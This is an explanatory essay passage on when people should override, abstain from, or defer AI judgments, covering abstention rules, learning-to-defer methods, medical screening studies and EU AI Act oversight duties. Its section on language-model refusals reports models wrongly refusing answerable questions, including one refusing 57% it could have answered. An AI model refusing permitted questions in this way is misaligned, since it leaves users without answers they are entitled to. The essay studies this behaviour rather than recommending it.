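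The researchers also tested how much software gains from knowing about errors. They ran the combination with and without a component that learned which labels people and networks tended to get wrong. The component helped most on the most distorted images, where it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 74.8%. On the least distorted ones, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.3%. But the software had learned the error patterns from images with known answers, and it had both judges' confidence on every image. It therefore had much more information than a user who has only heard that the AI is bad at identifying wrens.

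### Why confidence alone is not enough

A user without such data might try a simple rule, such as following whoever is more confident or averaging the two probabilities. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that, on yes-or-no questions, any fixed rule that uses only the two probabilities will sometimes be less accurate than the worse judge, unless it almost always follows the same judge. This is true even when both judges are *calibrated*, meaning that when a judge puts the chance of yes at 75%, the answer is yes 75% of the time.

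Suppose a user and an AI each estimate the chance that a bird is a Cactus Wren on 90 photographs:

| Photographs | Her estimate | AI's estimate | Actual Cactus Wrens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 33% | 0 |
| 60 | 75% | 100% | 60 |
| 10 | 100% | 33% | 10 |

Both judges are calibrated. She gives 75% to 80 photographs, of which 60 show Cactus Wrens, and the AI gives 33% to 30, of which 10 do. But on the first 20 photographs, both simple rules give the answer Cactus Wren and are always wrong. Each rule gets 70 of the 90 right, as she does, while the AI gets 80. With another 90 photographs on which she and the AI swap places, each judge alone gets 150 of the 180 right, but each rule gets only 140.

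Her 75% is an average over all the photographs on which she says it, and it does not hold for the ones on which the AI disagrees with her. A developer who had recorded both judgments and the outcomes could see this and answer no on those photographs, which would get all 180 right. Using judges whose evidence is independent would also avoid the problem. But as Peng and colleagues point out, nobody can generally guarantee that independence for a person and an AI, and it would be risky to assume it in a region that both find hard.

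The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also assumes that judges are scored by how many answers they get right. If the score is instead the squared error of a probability, the average of the two judges' probabilities never has a larger error than the worse judge's.

Peng and colleagues allow one exception, when a calibrated judge is completely certain. The other can then safely defer to her, because nothing the other knows could change the answer. A team can therefore let one judge make most decisions and have the other correct only obvious errors. For some images in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, for example, all six people who saw them classified them correctly with high confidence, while at least four of the five networks got them wrong. People could safely have overruled the networks on images like those.

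Being nearly certain isn't enough for the guarantee to hold, because a judge who reports 95% confidence may be right much less often on the cases where the other judge disagrees. People who feel very confident may also be far from certain to be right. In the ChatBench data, workers who called themselves very confident were right only 79% of the time.

When the user and the AI find the same cases hard, the exception seldom applies, because few of the AI's errors on those cases are obvious to her. If the AI labels a heron a House Wren, the birdwatcher can see the mistake at once and correct it without being taught about failure regions. If it labels a Cactus Wren a House Wren, she has only her own weak opinion to weigh against the AI's.

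## Declining, delaying or hedging a decision

If only right answers are counted, as in the thousand-question example, a blank is as bad as a mistake, but outside exams it is usually less harmful. A birdwatcher who files a photograph under "wren, species unknown" loses some detail from her records but doesn't add a false sighting. If leaving a case undecided is less harmful to her than an error, knowing where the AI errs can help her even if she can't correct any of its labels.

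### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to decline grew out of research on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits a later paper by Chow, from 1970, with the cost-based model of abstention. *Chow's rule* is to abstain when the expected cost of the best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs *w*, abstaining costs *a*, and the best answer has a probability *p* of being right, she should abstain whenever

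> *p* < 1 − *a*/*w*

In the example of the thousand questions, suppose the user is no better than the AI on the 200 in R and can't tell which of its answers there are right. If a wrong answer loses 10 points and no answer loses 4, she should abstain when the chance of being right is below 60%. Accepting the AI's answer loses 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average in R and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 elsewhere, so she should abstain on every question in R and on none of the others. Knowing where the AI errs therefore saves her 2 points per question in R, or 400 in all, although it did not help her when only right answers counted.

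*Coverage* here is the share of cases that get an answer, not the coverage that Stringham and colleagues measure. If she leaves the least reliable cases blank first, the error rate among the remaining answers falls as coverage falls.

| What she does | Coverage | Errors among answers given | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 16% | 1,600 |
| Abstains on a random half of R | 90% | 11% | 1,400 |
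| Abstains on all of R | 80% | 5% | 1,200 |
| Abstains on 200 questions picked at random | 80% | 16% | 2,080 |
| Abstains on everything | 0% | – | 4,000 |

Leaving 200 questions blank at random costs more than answering them all, so abstaining, like overriding, pays only on the right cases.

A low error rate can also hide low coverage. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a test on which Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions it could have answered.

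The saving of 400 depends on the penalty for a blank. If the penalty is 6 or more, abstaining in R saves nothing. The saving grows as the penalty falls, and peaks at 880 when the penalty is 1.6, which is the average penalty for accepting an answer across all 1,000 questions. Below 1.6, a user who didn't know where R was would do best to leave everything blank, and knowing where it was would help her by identifying the 800 questions she could answer.

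Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. Suppose a bird classifier is right only 40% of the time when it reports "House Wren" with 70% confidence. Software that absta​ins below 60% confidence will still show the label. A birdwatcher who knows the true rate can set a higher threshold for that label, even if she can't identify wrens herself.

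### When the AI withholds its answer

When an AI abstains, somebody usually still has to decide, whereas a user who abstains leaves the decision unmade. If the software hides the AI's answers in R, a user who is 30% accurate there has to answer all 200 questions herself, at a cost of 1,400, compared with 1,200 for the AI's answers.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied an AI that sorted through photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and filtered out those with no animal. On existing labels, individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate and the AI was 97.2% accurate. The AI deferred to a person whenever its score fell in an uncertain middle range, which happened on about 1% of photographs. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept, but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it passed on.

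The researchers then chose 80 of the deferred photographs, half of which the AI had got wrong, and showed them to 198 people. Each person saw 20 with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

People were right on 58.4% of the photographs with no message and 61.9% of those with only the notice. Bondi and colleagues think people may have concentrated harder because they took the notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult. Showing people the AI's prediction did harm overall. On photographs the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

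The notice helped, but people also did worse on the photographs the AI got wrong. When they couldn't see its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly. On those it had misclassified, they were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Hiding a wrong prediction kept them from being misled by it but didn't help them see the animal.

The participants had to label every photograph. At the costs in the example, labelling a photograph with 61.9% accuracy has an expected cost of 3.8, against 4 for leaving it blank, so the two options would have been almost equally good. Conservationists who use these cameras might do better to keep every photograph on which the filter deferred, only about 50 in every 5,000, for the next stage, when volunteers or another AI identify the species. An empty photograph would then waste a few seconds of someone's time.

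Clinicians have less room to leave a case open. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 of them to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, or any combination. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong score and a few correct ones, to imitate an imperfect filter.

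| For the conditions with unreliable scores | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to about their level without AI, but clinicians kept missing needed ones. The difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, while the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. These clinicians decided differently when told that the AI had abstained than they would have without it, but researchers usually evaluate such systems with simulations that assume the decisions would be the same.

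Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI gave no score for a condition, some clinicians took this to mean that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had confirmed on screen that it didn't mean that. The conditions that the AI did score may also have come to mind more easily. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed too. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians.

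### Refusals and doubts from language models

A refusal from a language model is an unreliable sign that a question is hard. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions that models had answered with "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the penalties in the example, an answer with a 66% chance of being right has an average penalty of 3.4, so a user would be slightly better off with these answers than with blanks. The models' own accounts did not help, because they classed the question as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases.

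People also dislike refusals. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mixture of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones but were more satisfied with them than with refusals. A bare refusal scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.91 for people who saw two refusals. For people who saw four, it reached only 1.41, a rise that could be due to chance. People also did not think a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer.

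The participants had no decision to make and lost nothing by believing a false answer, so we can't use their ratings to judge whether refusals improve decisions. The ratings matter to developers who train models on users' ratings, because such training would reward a confident error more than an honest refusal.

An AI can also answer while expressing doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares several ways of displaying that doubt. Marking uncertainty on individual words led people to agree with the AI more, apparently without helping them detect its errors. By contrast, in the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words led people to decline more bad advice. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer, or for the relations within it, made people less confident in their own final answers. When it was shown for relations, people also clicked fewer links and searched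 the web less, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

### Whether people decline when they can

A user can still decline to answer a question after seeing an AI's answer, but she may no longer consider doing so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and let people decline any of them. They chose questions that the AI model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

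In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In another experiment, access to the AI raised people's average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. In one version, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder beside every question. Under Chow's rule, they should have declined whenever they were less than 50% sure. People without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, while people with access to it declined 8% and got 16% right. If these percentages are shares of all six questions, people without AI lost about half a cent per question and people with access to it lost about six cents, whereas declining every question would have lost them nothing.

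Nobody had taught these participants that the AI was bad at such questions. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how language models fail would make them willing to say "I don't know" again. This would be worth testing because declining to answer takes no knowledge of films, so a lesson could help even people who couldn't answer any of the questions. The results may not apply to an AI that is usually right, since it would then be sensible to decline less often.

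### Milder, smaller and provisional decisions

There are often options between acting on an answer and declining to act that do less damage if the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI diagnoses a disease. Giving a strong treatment to a patient without the disease does 10 units of harm, as does leaving a patient with the disease untreated. The correct choice does none. The doctor thinks the AI has a 90% chance of being right, then learns that the chance is only 60% for patients like this one. If she can only give the strong treatment or no treatment, she should still give it, so knowing this doesn't help her.

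Suppose there is also a milder treatment, with a loss of 3 whether or not the patient has the disease. At 90%, the strong treatment is still best, with an expected loss of 1. At 60%, its expected loss is 4, so she should switch to the milder one, which reduces the expected loss by 1. She still thinks the patient probably has the disease, and she has no better diagnosis than the AI's. Her doubt is useful because the milder treatment is best whenever the chance of disease is between 30% and 70%.

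Reducing the stake helps only in some cases. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a $10,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses $5,000 if he doesn't. She should lend if the chance of repayment is above five in six. A $2,000 loan has a fifth of the gain and a fifth of the loss, so the threshold is the same, and either the full loan or no loan is at least as good on average. The smaller loan makes sense if a large loss would hurt her disproportionately, or if its outcome would help her decide whether to lend more.

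Marking a decision as provisional helps if someone can reverse it in time. Suppose the user in the thousand-question example accepts the AI's answers in R but marks them as provisional, which adds a loss of 0.5 per question. If someone catches half the wrong answers before they do any harm, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 3.5 per question, which is lower than for accepting the answers outright (6) or leaving them blank (4). Marking the other 800 answers as well would raise their expected loss from 0.5 to 0.75 each, so she still needs to know where R is. Someone also has to review the marked answers, because otherwise marking them adds 0.5 per question without correcting any errors.

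### When declining does harm

In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding treatment was itself a decision. The researchers note that in acute respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one. If the first does 10 units of harm and the second does 4, a clinician should treat whenever the chance of the condition is above 29%. A clinician in doubt should therefore lean toward treating, but the clinicians who saw that the AI had deferred treated too little.

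Waiting also causes a loss, which tends to grow. If a blank causes a loss of 4 on the first day and 1 more for each further day, after two days the loss equals that from the AI's doubtful answer in R. After that, the user would have done better to accept the answer at the start. In an emergency, that point may come within minutes.

Declining can also harm other people. Suppose the thousand questions are loan applications and R consists of applicants with short credit histories. If 300 of the applicants are recent immigrants and 150 of those are in R, a lender who abstains throughout R leaves half the immigrants without a decision, compared with 7% of the other applicants (50 of 700). The lender's error rate falls, but people who would have repaid go without a loan. Chow's rule accounts for this harm only if the lender includes it in the cost of abstaining.

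Some jobs don't let people decline to decide. A judge at a bail hearing has to release the defendant or detain him, and delaying the ruling keeps him in custody. She may still be able to hedge, for instance by releasing him on conditions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be given information about where those systems may err and the power to act on it. In the European Commission's text, *Article 13* requires a provider's instructions to include the system's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people. *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or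 reverse the system's output in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

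Neither article ensures a better decision. An overseer may learn from the instructions that a system is right on only 40% of some group of cases, and she may then reject its output. But the articles don't require her to be more accurate than the system on those cases, and they don't require a safe default for when she isn't. The stop button halts the right answers along with the wrong ones. In the thousand-question example, stopping the AI and leaving everything blank would raise the total loss from 1,600 to 4,000.

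The European Commission's text of *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. A regulator could read "necessary competence" to include competence on the cases the system gets wrong. It could also argue that a power to override doesn't serve Article 14's aim of preventing or minimising risks if the overseer has nothing better to replace the output with. Both readings are plausible, but neither is explicit in the text.

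Article 14 does set a rule for doubtful cases with one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can pick a person out of a crowd by their face. The organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An official who isn't sure can withhold confirmation without knowing who the person is. But EU or national lawmakers can make a large exception by waiving the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

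## Passing hard cases to someone more able

A birdwatcher who can't tell two species of wren apart can leave her photograph unlabelled or email it to an ornithologist. Emailing it is worthwhile if the ornithologist identifies this kind of bird correctly often enough to justify the time or money the help takes.

In the thousand-question example, suppose an expert gets 75% of the questions in R right and charges a fee of *f* points for each. A wrong answer still loses 10 points, so referring a question loses *f* + 0.25 × 10 = *f* + 2.5 points on average. Leaving it blank loses 4, so referral is better only if the fee is below 1.5. If the user had to answer every question, her alternative would be the AI's answer, which loses 6 on average, and referral would be better at any fee below 3.5.

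At a fee of 1, referring all 200 questions brings the total cost for the thousand to 1,100, compared with 1,200 for leaving the 200 blank and 1,600 for accepting all the AI's answers.

### Which cases to send first

Now suppose the expert has time for only 50 of the 200 questions. Which ones she gets should depend on how likely she is to be right on each, as well as how likely the AI is. Sending her the 50 on which the AI is least likely to be right ignores her own chances.

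Suppose half the questions in R are vaguely worded, the other half are about tax law, and the expert is a tax lawyer. Averaged over both halves, the AI is still 40% accurate and the expert 75%.

| | Vague questions | Tax questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 30% | 50% |
| Expert's accuracy | 55% | 95% |
| Cost of accepting the AI's answer | 7 | 5 |
| Cost of leaving a blank | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of referring, at a fee of 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

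The AI is less accurate on the vague questions, so a rule based on its uncertainty would send those to the lawyer first. But she would improve on the AI's accuracy by only 25 percentage points on those questions, compared with 45 on the tax questions. She is also wrong so often on the vague questions that leaving them blank would be better even if she worked for free.

| What the user does with R (blanks for the rest) | Total cost for the thousand questions |
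|---|---|
| Refers nothing | 1,200 |
| Refers 50 vague questions | 1,275 |
| Refers 50 questions picked at random | 1,175 |
| Refers 50 tax questions | 1,075 |
| Refers all 200 questions | 1,100 |
| Refers all 100 tax questions | 950 |

Fifty well-chosen referrals are better than 200 indiscriminate ones. The user should rank cases by how much better the expert would do than the best alternative, then refer from the top of the list until the expert runs out of time or would do no better. If the user must answer every case, the best alternative is usually the AI's answer, so the ranking depends on the AI's expected error minus the expert's. If some cases take the expert longer, the user should rank all cases by the improvement per minute of the expert's time.

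### Photographs of the retina

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade its severity from 1 to 5. A patient with a grade of 3 or more needs to see a specialist soon. The researchers trained a neural network to decide whether a patient met that threshold. They tested it on photographs that several doctors had graded separately and then discussed until they agreed on a grade, which served as the right answer.

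Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network about 4% of the time. A hospital that had to use one or the other for every photograph would choose the network. Yet on about 5% of the photographs, the doctors were less likely to err than the network. What the paper calls optimal triage gave some photographs to the network and the rest to doctors, which lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

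To decide who should get which photograph, Raghu and colleagues calculated a *triage score*:

> triage score = expected human error − expected AI error

The network took the photographs with the highest scores. Nobody knows either error in advance, so the researchers trained two small extra networks to predict them. A simpler score that used only the main network's uncertainty also beat both the doctors alone and the network alone, but by less than the score that included predicted human error. Uncertainty alone can therefore be a useful guide when the recipient does well on the cases the AI finds hard. Ranking the photographs by the true difference in error gave a much larger gain, but this requires knowing the answers.

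The fall from 4% to 3.5% came partly from choosing which photographs went to the doctors and partly from having more doctors look at each of those. When the network took a share of the photographs, the researchers gave the doctors' spare time to the rest. If the network handled half, for example, each remaining photograph could have two doctors' grades instead of one.

Raghu and colleagues trained their predictor of human error on whether doctors disagreed with each other. A photograph that misleads every doctor in the same way produces no disagreement, so the predictor would count it as easy for people. If the photograph also misled the network, the triage score could send it to a doctor who was almost certain to get it wrong.

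### Training the AI and the routing rule together

Raghu and colleagues took a finished classifier and added a routing rule. Researchers on *learning to defer* often train the two together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a method for a single expert:

1. The developer collects past cases, each with the right answer and the answer the expert gave.
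2. She sets up a classifier, which answers cases, and a *rejector*, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer.
3. She scores the pair as one system. If the rejector keeps a case, the classifier's mistake counts. If it defers, the expert's mistake counts, plus any charge for asking.
4. She trains both parts to make the system's total loss as small as possible.

The best possible rejector defers whenever

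> chance that the classifier's best answer is right ≤ chance that the expert is right − charge for asking

where the charge is in units of one error. This is the rule of relative error again. The rejector can't see information that only the expert has, but it can learn from the records that she tends to be right on cases that look a certain way.

A computer can't easily minimise the system's loss directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. A classifier for five-option questions gets six outputs, which are positive and add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

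> −log(output for the right answer) − *e* × log(output for "defer")

where *e* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong. On cases the expert got wrong, training rewards only the right answer. On cases she got right, it rewards deferring as well. Mozannar and Sontag prove that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible rule when asking is free. For a tax question on which the classifier's best answer has a 50% chance of being right and the expert has a 95% chance, the output for that answer settles at 0.50/1.95, or 26%, and the output for "defer" at 0.95/1.95, or 49%. The system defers because the second figure is higher.

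Training the parts together lets a classifier with limited capacity concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert always gets right. The classifier can only draw a straight line between the possible answers. If it learns from all the cases, its line probably won't separate the answers well in either group. If it leaves the larger group to the expert, it can fit its line to the smaller one. A developer who trains the classifier this way changes where the AI errs, which a user who has only learned the AI's failure regions can't do.

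However, the method chooses between two parties, and both may be weak. On a vague question, the classifier has a 30% chance of being right and the expert 55%, so the rule passes the question to the expert, even after allowing for the fee of 1, which is a tenth of the loss from an error. But the user would do better to leave the question blank.

A developer can fix this by adding "leave it blank" as another option, with a constant cost of 4. This fits easily into the framework because, as Mozannar and Sontag point out, deferring to an expert with a constant cost is mathematically the same as abstaining at that cost. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), a thesis with guarantees for both kinds of method, likewise describes constant-cost abstention as a special case. In the example, the extended rule would send tax questions to the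 lawyer and leave the vague ones blank.

### Several experts with limited time

In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) extend the method to a group of experts. The system estimates each expert's chance of being right on each case, so it can send a photograph of a wren to the expert who knows wrens rather than the one who knows gulls. They compare two ways of making these estimates. In theory, if Mozannar and Sontag's method is extended directly, errors in the estimate for one expert spread to the estimates for the others. Estimating separately whether each expert will be right avoids this in theory, though they found trade-offs in practice. They also give a procedure for choosing a subset of the experts to consult, and they tested their methods on classifying galaxies, skin lesions and hate speech.

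A rule that always picks the best expert may send her more cases than she can handle. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes an earlier method by Alves and colleagues (2024) that limits each expert's workload and assigns cases using advance estimates of each expert's error. The 2026 paper adds a queue, in which a deferred case waits until the expert is free, so deferring it is worse when more cases are already ahead of it.

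Suppose each day a tax question waits in the lawyer's queue adds 1 to its cost. Referral costs 1.5 without a wait and leaving the answer blank costs 4, so referral is worthwhile only if the wait is under two and a half days. If the lawyer answers ten questions a day, the user should stop referring them when about 25 are waiting. Whether to refer a question therefore depends on the length of the queue as well as the chance of an AI error.

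The system may also have to learn who is good at what as cases arrive. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) combines this learning with a long-run limit on each person's or model's share of the work. If the only constraint were a shared budget, a manager could send every case to one cheap and accurate recipient, but staff also have limited hours.

Records of expert answers are often scarce as well. With a fee of 1, the user gains from a referral only if the expert is more than 70% accurate on that kind of case. An expert whose true accuracy is 55% has about a 13% chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 test questions right, and so appearing to at least break even. More test questions would help, but someone has to pay the expert to answer them. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) studies how to spend a limited budget for expert answers while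 the referral rule is still being trained, a problem that, according to the paper, earlier research mostly left aside. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also addresses the shortage of expert examples.

*One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) acknowledges a further weakness in much of this research. Its own tests used simulated experts, which made it easier to vary their costs and specialities. It says that the field typically relies on answers collected beforehand and assumes that experts behave the same way in training and in use. The study of acute respiratory failure by Jabbour and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because clinicians seem to have made different treatment decisions when they knew the AI had deferred.

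### Deferral in breast and tuberculosis screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, tested a routing system called CoDoC on records from real screening programmes. Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial diagnostic AI, so CoDoC works with one as it stands. For each past case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether the clinicians or the AI did better in each range of scores. It then passes a new case to a clinician if the AI's score falls in a range where the clinicians did better.

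Doctors judge screening by *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease that it flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without it that it clears. CoDoC can favour either. The table gives results for mammograms, with settings that favour specificity, and for two of the five commercial systems that the researchers tested on chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
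|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 64.4% / 96.5% |
| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms (NYU Langone Health) | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, system 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, system 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

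The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. The standard there is double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third sometimes gives an opinion. When CoDoC deferred to this process, it raised specificity without lowering sensitivity and cut readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The NYU result looks more dramatic but is less certain, because the test set included only about 30 women with cancer.

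The tuberculosis results come from nearly 24,000 people screened in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half of whom the researchers kept for testing. All five systems did better overall than the radiologists, but CoDoC still improved three of the systems by passing some X-rays to a radiologist. For system 3, it raised specificity by five percentage points, with a radiologist reading one X-ray for every 3.8 people. A person can therefore be weaker than the AI overall and still be worth consulting if she is stronger on the cases she receives.

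CoDoC did not significantly improve the other two systems, which were the most accurate. To check whether a better rule could have, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of the confidence score and trained it on the test answers, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even then it barely improved on the AI. Any rule based on the confidence score alone would have had the same problem. A rule that also used the image or the patient's age might have found some useful cases to pass on, but nobody tested this.

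The paper does not report how accurate the readers were on the deferred cases, but the UK mammogram results allow a rough comparison with the AI. With one reader, CoDoC deferred about 15% of cases and raised specificity by 2.6 percentage points. If the AI's own threshold for flagging cancer stayed the same, the readers' accuracy on the healthy women in that group must have been roughly 17 percentage points higher than the AI's would have been. That difference is enough to justify sending them the cases, but the readers could have been right about 95% of these women or only 60%, which would matter to a patient.

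The results also come from opinions that readers had given years earlier, as part of their ordinary work. None of them knew that a computer had singled out a case as one for a human. CoDoC did improve results for every reader in the UK test whose opinions it had not learned from. But Dvijotham and colleagues say that only prospective studies can show what happens when clinicians and the system work together. (Google, which employed most of the researchers, funded the work.)

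*Improving the Reliability of Medical Diagnostic Models through Rule-Based Decision Deferral* (Bereska, Marquering and colleagues, 2023) reports that its diagnostic model would have been wrong on 17 of the 31 decisions it deferred. The deferral rule was good at finding the model's errors, but this figure alone doesn't show how many a doctor would have corrected. A doctor who was right on half of the 31 decisions would have got only one or two more right than the model, which would have been right on 14.

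### Mammograms the AI is unsure about

A Dutch study published in the journal *Radiology* in 2025 tested a way to divide mammogram readings between an AI and radiologists. Sarah Verboom and her colleagues used 41,469 mammograms taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. For each mammogram, the AI gave a probability of cancer and a separate measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers chose the cut-offs on half the data and tested them on the other half.

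*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists had to read only 61.9% of the mammograms under a hybrid strategy. The strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for double reading of every mammogram, and the recall rates were nearly identical. To find about as many cancers alone, the AI would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many as the radiologists did.

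This strategy used only the AI's uncertainty, without any estimate of human error. It could easily have failed, because radiologists "also made more mistakes" on the examinations the AI was less certain about, as Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. It worked because the AI's performance fell further than theirs. At the same specificity, the AI found a smaller share of the cancers than the radiologists did among the mammograms it was uncertain about. Among those it was confident about, it did about as well as they did (85.4% against 88.9%, a difference that could be due to chance). In this case the AI's uncertainty happened to track the difference between its error and the radiologists'.

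None of the published summaries gives the radiologists' accuracy on the uncertain mammograms. Estimates from the other figures put the share of cancers they found anywhere from about 64% to about 92%, depending on whether the calculation starts from the detection rate or from the number of cancers found at screening. This range is too wide to show much about how accurate they were.

Under this strategy, two radiologists read any mammogram the AI was unsure about, as they would have done without the AI. The benefit was the time saved on the other mammograms. A screening programme could spend that time on the hard ones, as Raghu and colleagues did with their doctors' spare grades, but the mammogram study did not test this. It also used past readings, so it could not show how radiologists would perform if they spent the whole day on difficult mammograms.

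### When a user can pass a case on

In both screening studies, radiologists were already available to read the deferred cases, an advantage many users lack. Telling a user to "seek expert advice" gives her a usable alternative only if she knows whom to ask and that person can help.

The person who receives a hard case needs to be skilled at the kind of case the AI gets wrong, which seniority doesn't guarantee. The organisation should test her on past cases of that kind before telling staff to rely on her. If the input lacks information that anyone would need, passing the case on only adds a delay. She also needs time to work on the case, and the user needs a way to postpone the decision until she answers.

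Someone must have the authority to act on the answer. If the ornithologist identifies the bird but the database accepts only the software's label, her identification has no effect. UK breast screening makes arbitration part of the process, so a third reader's opinion can settle a case.

Finally, the user must be able to refer a question without being penalized for it. Suppose referring a tax question saves her employer 2.5 points, but she loses standing worth 3 points because her manager sees each referral as a sign of incompetence. She then has a good reason to leave the question blank or silently accept the AI's answer, and teaching her more about where the AI errs won't change that.

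Removing the penalty can lead to too many referrals. If the user can ask the lawyer without penalty and her employer pays the fee, she may refer the vague questions too, which will delay the tax questions. Knowing where the AI errs helps here if she also knows where the lawyer errs. If she is told that the AI is weak on both vague questions and tax questions, she knows when to worry, but she also needs to know that the lawyer is good at tax questions and poor at vague ones to decide which to send.

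### What an organisation can do that a user can't

Raghu and colleagues describe routing from the point of view of a planner who divides a fixed amount of human effort among all the cases. A user is rarely in that position. She sees one case at a time, can't move a colleague from easy cases to hard ones, and has no say in which AI her employer buys.

Knowing where the AI errs can therefore be worth different amounts to each of them. If a user has to answer every question and is no better than the AI in R, learning where R is doesn't help her. If she may leave questions blank, it saves 400 points per thousand questions. If her employer can also hire the tax lawyer for all 100 tax questions, it saves 650.

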